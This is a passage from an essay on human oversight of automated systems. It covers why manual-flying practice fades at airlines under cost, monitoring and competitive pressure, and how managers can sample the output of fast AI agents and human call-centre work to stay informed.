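Most of these practices reduce output now in return for a benefit that nobody sees until something goes wrong. Suppose a plant's weekly hour of manual control prevents one serious accident every 20 years on average, and a new manager abolishes it to save money. If he stays four years, there is about an 81% chance that no such accident will happen in that time. He will then have cut costs without any visible harm, and his successor will have no reason to bring the practice back. Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. That investment is also hardest to justify for these systems.

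Manual flying shows that a practice can fade even when nearly everyone approves of it. According to RASG-PA, flight data from three large airlines showed that pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports that in a 2019 survey by the airlines' trade association, only 36% of pilots said their employer's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. Some restrictions are sensible, such as a ban in bad weather.

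Pilots also avoid chances to practise flying by hand. Airlines use software that flags flights outside normal limits, and pilots are more likely to exceed those limits when flying by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of about two dozen airlines in which one respondent said pilots "don't want to show up as being the bad guys." Another said less experienced pilots, who most needed the practice, did less of it than experienced ones. RASG-PA recommends that airlines accept more variation from crews who are practising.

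The FAA advises against quotas for manual flying unless there is scientific evidence for them. A pilot who is short of a ten-hour monthly quota might fly by hand at the end of the month even when he is tired or the airspace is crowded. Letting him decide when to fly by hand is safer on any given day, but makes it easier for him never to practise.

Competition also discourages hands-on practice. An airline that trains its pilots more than its rivals do has higher costs, and passengers can't see the difference when they buy a ticket. A rule that binds every airline removes that disadvantage. The FAA requires all US airlines to include certain hand-flown manoeuvres in their training, but its guidance on manual flying with passengers aboard is only advice. Most companies that direct AI agents face no such rule, and a company that set aside a day a week for work without AI would worry about rivals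 that didn't.

### When the machine works faster than people

An overseer can do or inspect only a tiny sample of what a fast system produces, but that sample can still be informative. If the call-centre manager takes calls himself and one in ten is hard, 22 calls give him a 90% chance of getting at least one hard call. That takes less than two hours, whether the centre handles a thousand calls a day or a million. For a problem that comes up once in 200 calls, he would need 460 calls, or about 36 hours on the phone, to have the same chance of meeting it, so he would do better to ask the staff which calls to listen to.

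Speed makes mistakes more harmful, because a fast system may repeat one thousands of times before anyone checks a sample of its output. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish correcting individual outputs as they appear from a slower kind of oversight, which looks for patterns in days or weeks of results and changes the system to prevent future harm. The slower kind can find unfairness that no single decision would reveal. An overseer can use these patterns to decide where to look, but she may still have to read some of the cases to find out why a pattern exists.

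Methods that people can't follow are a more serious obstacle. Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work at a speed and by methods the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise the person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Few companies are likely to slow their agents down for this reason, except perhaps for decisions where a mistake would be disastrous.

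Doing the work can even mislead a goal-setter if the machine does it differently from people. Suppose an AI agent now takes most of the centre's calls, and can solve in two minutes a hard problem that would take a person 20. A manager who answers the phone to keep in practice will learn that hard problems take a long time, and may limit help that the agent could give quickly. He will still learn what callers want and when they consider a problem solved, which doesn't depend on who answers. He could learn which problems are difficult for the agent by giving it some of the calls he has already taken and comparing the results.
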